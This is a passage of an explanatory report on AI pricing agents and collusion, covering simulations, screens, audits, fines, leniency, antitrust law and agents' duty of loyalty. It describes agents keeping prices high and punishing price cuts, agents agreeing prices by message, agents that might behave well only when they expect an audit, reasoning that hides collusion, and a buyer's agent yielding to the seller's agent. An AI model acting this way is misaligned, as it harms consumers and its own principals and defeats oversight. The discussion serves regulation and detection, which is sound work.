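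The extra seller in Garra's experiment lowered prices the most, but the score of −0.367 exaggerates how far they fell below the competitive level. Adding a third seller reduces the competitive price from about 1.47 to 1.38. It also narrows the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices to roughly a third of its former size, so a small difference in price has a larger effect on the score. The average price of 1.33 was only about 4% below the new competitive level. The extra seller also ignored its rivals, so they could not persuade or threaten it into raising its price, whereas a real newcomer might join the cartel. The result also depends on how the extra seller's random prices are drawn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that a seller drawing mostly very high prices can push the market towards the monopoly level.

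### Screens and audits

A statistical screen searches a market's prices or bids for signs of collusion, such as unusually uniform prices or bidders that seem to take turns winning. Screens can cover many markets cheaply, but most of the markets they flag may have no collusion. Suppose 10 of 1,000 markets have collusion, and a screen flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. It will flag 8 markets with collusion and about 50 without. The CMA is screening for algorithmic collusion, but uses the results alongside other evidence.

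AI agents make pricing patterns harder to interpret. Two sellers may charge the same price without colluding, because they run on the same model or face the same costs. Colluders could also avoid detection by adding small random changes to their prices. Prices alone can't reveal whether sellers would punish a rival for cutting its price, as Tran and Yu's trained agents showed.

Auditors can also experiment on the agents. Tran and Yu's method of copying a market and forcing one seller to cut its price would work on real pricing agents if the auditor had their models, prompts and memories. An auditor could also cut off communication between agents and see whether prices fall, a test two Romanian lawyers describe in Adevărul's *Cum poate inteligența artificială să mențină prețurile ridicate*. The lawyers would treat a fall as a clue rather than proof of an illegal agreement, since something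 else might have changed at the same time.

Audits depend on good records, so Idowu and colleagues recommend logging agents' messages, actions and memory changes from the start. They also recommend choosing some audits at random, because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect an audit. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that reading an agent's reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion. Closer supervision while an agent works may not be enough either. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez found that the best way to intervene in pricing decisions differed between models, and that one model kept its prices high whatever they tried.

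### Why private bargains are harder to check

A phone-case shop shows the same price to everyone, so an investigator can collect thousands of such prices without the shop's permission and compare them with its rivals' prices and its costs. But when two agents bargain over a bicycle, only the people involved may learn the price, and the agents may leave no readable record, as the abstract on PYMNTS notes.

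Even with a full record, the investigator couldn't judge the price without knowing both principals' limits, and either might misreport theirs afterwards. Stocker and Lehr expect agents to replace some posted prices with individually negotiated ones, and argue that effective regulation will require new ways to measure the results.

An investigator who doesn't know the principals' price limits could arrange test sales in which she sets the limits herself. Suppose she sends each operator buyers who will pay up to $100 and pairs them with sellers who will accept $60. If one operator's agents overpay only when dealing with one company's agents, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. For shopping agents, she could use *TourMart*'s comparison between an agent's sales message and a plain description of the same product. However, an agent may recognise a test, and a small overcharge takes many sales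 to detect.

### Leniency and penalties

Leniency programmes reward the first cartel member to report the cartel. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority now offers leniency to firms that have exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and pays informers up to £250,000.

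These rewards work only if someone knows about the collusion. If two pricing agents have learned to keep prices high without messaging each other, there may be no one who can confess. Detailed logs would help a firm discover what its agent had done and report it before its rivals did, but the same logs would be evidence against the firm if a rival reported first.

Idowu and colleagues describe a version that Banerjee proposed for software in 2023. A marketplace promises to make up the lost income of the first seller that undercuts a cartel, but only if the others retaliate. With a discount factor of 0.9, a phone-case shop that keeps its price at $30 expects profits worth $2,000. If it cuts to $29 and its rival retaliates forever, it gets only $399. If the marketplace then tops up its profit to $200 in every later period, the total is worth $2,199, so both shops want to cut first. In theory,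 prices return to the competitive level before the marketplace has to pay anything.

The shops could abuse such a generous promise. One might keep its price at cost and pretend to be retaliating, while the other collected $200 a period and shared the money with it. They would earn less than a cartel but more than by competing. The marketplace would need to limit the payments and distinguish real retaliation from staged.

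Penalties can work in simulations too. In Garra's experiment, the penalty brought sellers with the profit prompt to within about 2% of the competitive price. But Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly, which a regulator usually can't, and the penalty reduced profit immediately, whereas a real fine may arrive years after the agent set the price. Idowu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Q-learning programs nearly stopped colluding when they faced a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average. Two programs that both charged $30 would never pay that penalty, so it probably worked by discouraging either one from raising its price first.

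A marketplace can also punish an agent directly by taking away its tools, blocking its messages or banning it. The operator can evade these punishments by releasing a slightly different version under a new name. A penalty on the operator or the firm that used the agent is harder to escape.

Even large fines may not deter a cartel that is hard to find. In the UK, a firm can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover. If each phone-case shop sells ten cases a day at $30, its annual turnover is $109,500 and the maximum fine is $10,950. Colluding earns each shop an extra $200 a day, so the maximum fine equals about 55 days of extra profit. Most real sellers have thinner margins, which makes the fine larger compared with the gain. Individuals in the UK can also be convicted of a crime or banned from serving as directors.

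### When high prices break the law

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. All three require an agreement between independent parties, as the legal scholar Hovenkamp explains in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Agents that keep prices high merely by watching and reacting to each other may therefore break neither law. In Goodwin's *Could AI Agents Upend Antitrust?*, the antitrust lawyer Arman Oruc explains that a petrol station owner is allowed to copy the price across the street, but not to call the competitor and ask whether it will keep that price.

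Courts can infer an agreement from circumstances. In disputes over pricing software, they may consider whether many competitors adopted it, whether the provider invited them to set prices collectively, and whether the competitors acted against their own interests, according to PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*. The last factor is hard to apply to agents in a repeated game. A shop that refuses to undercut a rival gives up $199 today, but refusing is in its own interest if it expects the rival to retaliate against a price cut.

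Messages between agents could change the result. Suppose the two phone-case shops' agents email each other and agree to charge $30, as agents did in the vending-machine simulations. In the EU, the shops would probably be liable even if no employee knew. In its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which Prompers and colleagues quote, the European Commission compares an algorithm to an employee or consultant and states that the algorithm "remains under the firm's control". Prompers and colleagues expect regulators to ask whether the firm could have predicted or prevented the collusion. Good precautions may help the firm's case, but many authorities won't reduce a fine because of them.

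US law can also hold companies liable for what their human employees do. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though its purchasing agent had acted against instructions. A court could apply the same reasoning to software, but it would first have to decide whether two programs can make an agreement for their owners. Adam Cella said on a panel covered by MLex (2026) that it would be a "sticky situation" for antitrust law if separate algorithms learned to collude and talk to each other.

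The law is clearer when competitors share confidential data through one provider, as the government alleged in the RealPage case. According to Kelley Drye's *McDonald’s AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026), Daniel Glad of the Justice Department warned that competitors could face criminal charges if they use the same pricing tool and understand that it will use their private data to set one another's prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, by contrast, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim that Las Vegas hotels had conspired by licensing the same software. The court said its analysis might change if the provider had shared the hotels' confidential data among them.

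A customer sued McDonald's in October 2026 over a tool that allegedly uses competing franchisees' sales data to recommend menu prices. McDonald's denies the allegations and says that franchisees set their own prices and that the tool is optional.

### Whether the law reaches too little or too much

The gap for tacit collusion is older than AI. Hovenkamp quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who wrote in 1941 that firms that learn from experience will "sooner or later" act as though they had combined. But software may make the gap matter in more markets because it can watch and respond to many rivals at once. Appel's *Antitrust Law in an AI-driven Economy* (2024) proposes new regulations and suggests using AI to help draft and enforce them.

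A columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint, who warned nine years ago that the law could not deal with colluding algorithms, now argues that legal doctrine may reach too far. A firm could be punished for an outcome it neither chose nor foresaw, and a broad rule could forbid ordinary competition. Rediff's *CCI Chairperson Flags AI Risks In Digital Markets* (2026) reports that Ravneet Kaur, the head of India's competition authority, gave the example of an AI system that tracks a competitor's price and automatically matches or undercuts it. Customers often benefit when a shop does this. Kaur added that her agency does not want to intervene immediately whenever a new technology appears.

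A ban on high prices would be hard to apply, because a court would have to decide what each firm should have charged. A ban on agents that punish price cuts would be narrower, but an auditor would have to distinguish punishment from a normal response to competition. A more practical option is available in the UK, where the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and may be able to remedy coordination without first proving that the firms reached any understanding, for example by restricting the data that sellers receive. This suits tacit collusion because it can lower prices even if no one is at fault.

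### What an operator owes its principal

Competition law is poorly suited to a sale in which the buyer's agent takes a bribe, because the two sides are supposed to agree on a price and the harm comes from disloyalty rather than from a lack of competition among sellers. Agency law deals with disloyalty more directly. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, someone who acts for a principal must generally be loyal to that principal and may not take a payment from the other side without the principal's informed consent.

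Who owes this duty is less certain when the negotiator is a program. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. Any duty of loyalty would therefore fall on the operator. An operator might reply that it only supplies software, like the maker of a spreadsheet program. That reply is weaker if the operator decides how the agent bargains, takes a commission on the sale and advertises the agent as working for the buyer.

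New rules could remove doubt about who is liable. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, warns that agents could charge unreasonable commissions and suggests requiring them to act in their users' interests. On 30 October 2026, four UK regulators, including the CMA, published a joint DRCF statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), outlining how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

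An operator that represents both the buyer and the seller normally needs informed consent from both, as a real estate agent does in many US states. Even with consent, it can't press for a higher price and a lower one at the same time, so it can at best act as a fair mediator and should describe itself as one.

Consent also has to be meaningful. A shopper who reads in the terms of service that the operator "may receive compensation from partners" would not learn that the operator earns $2.50 more when she buys the $80 bicycle instead of the $75 one. Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books suggests that even a clear label may not protect her.

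Disloyalty can be easier to prove than a cartel. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), Cedar had advised the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel while taking a €10 million commission from the seller without the buyers' informed consent. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the commission belonged to the buyers, who did not have to show they had paid too much. The bicycle buyer could make a similar claim if she discovered that the seller's operator had paid hers $5. If her agent had given in only because the seller's agent asked it to, there would be no payment to recover, and she would have to show her operator had been careless or had broken its contract.
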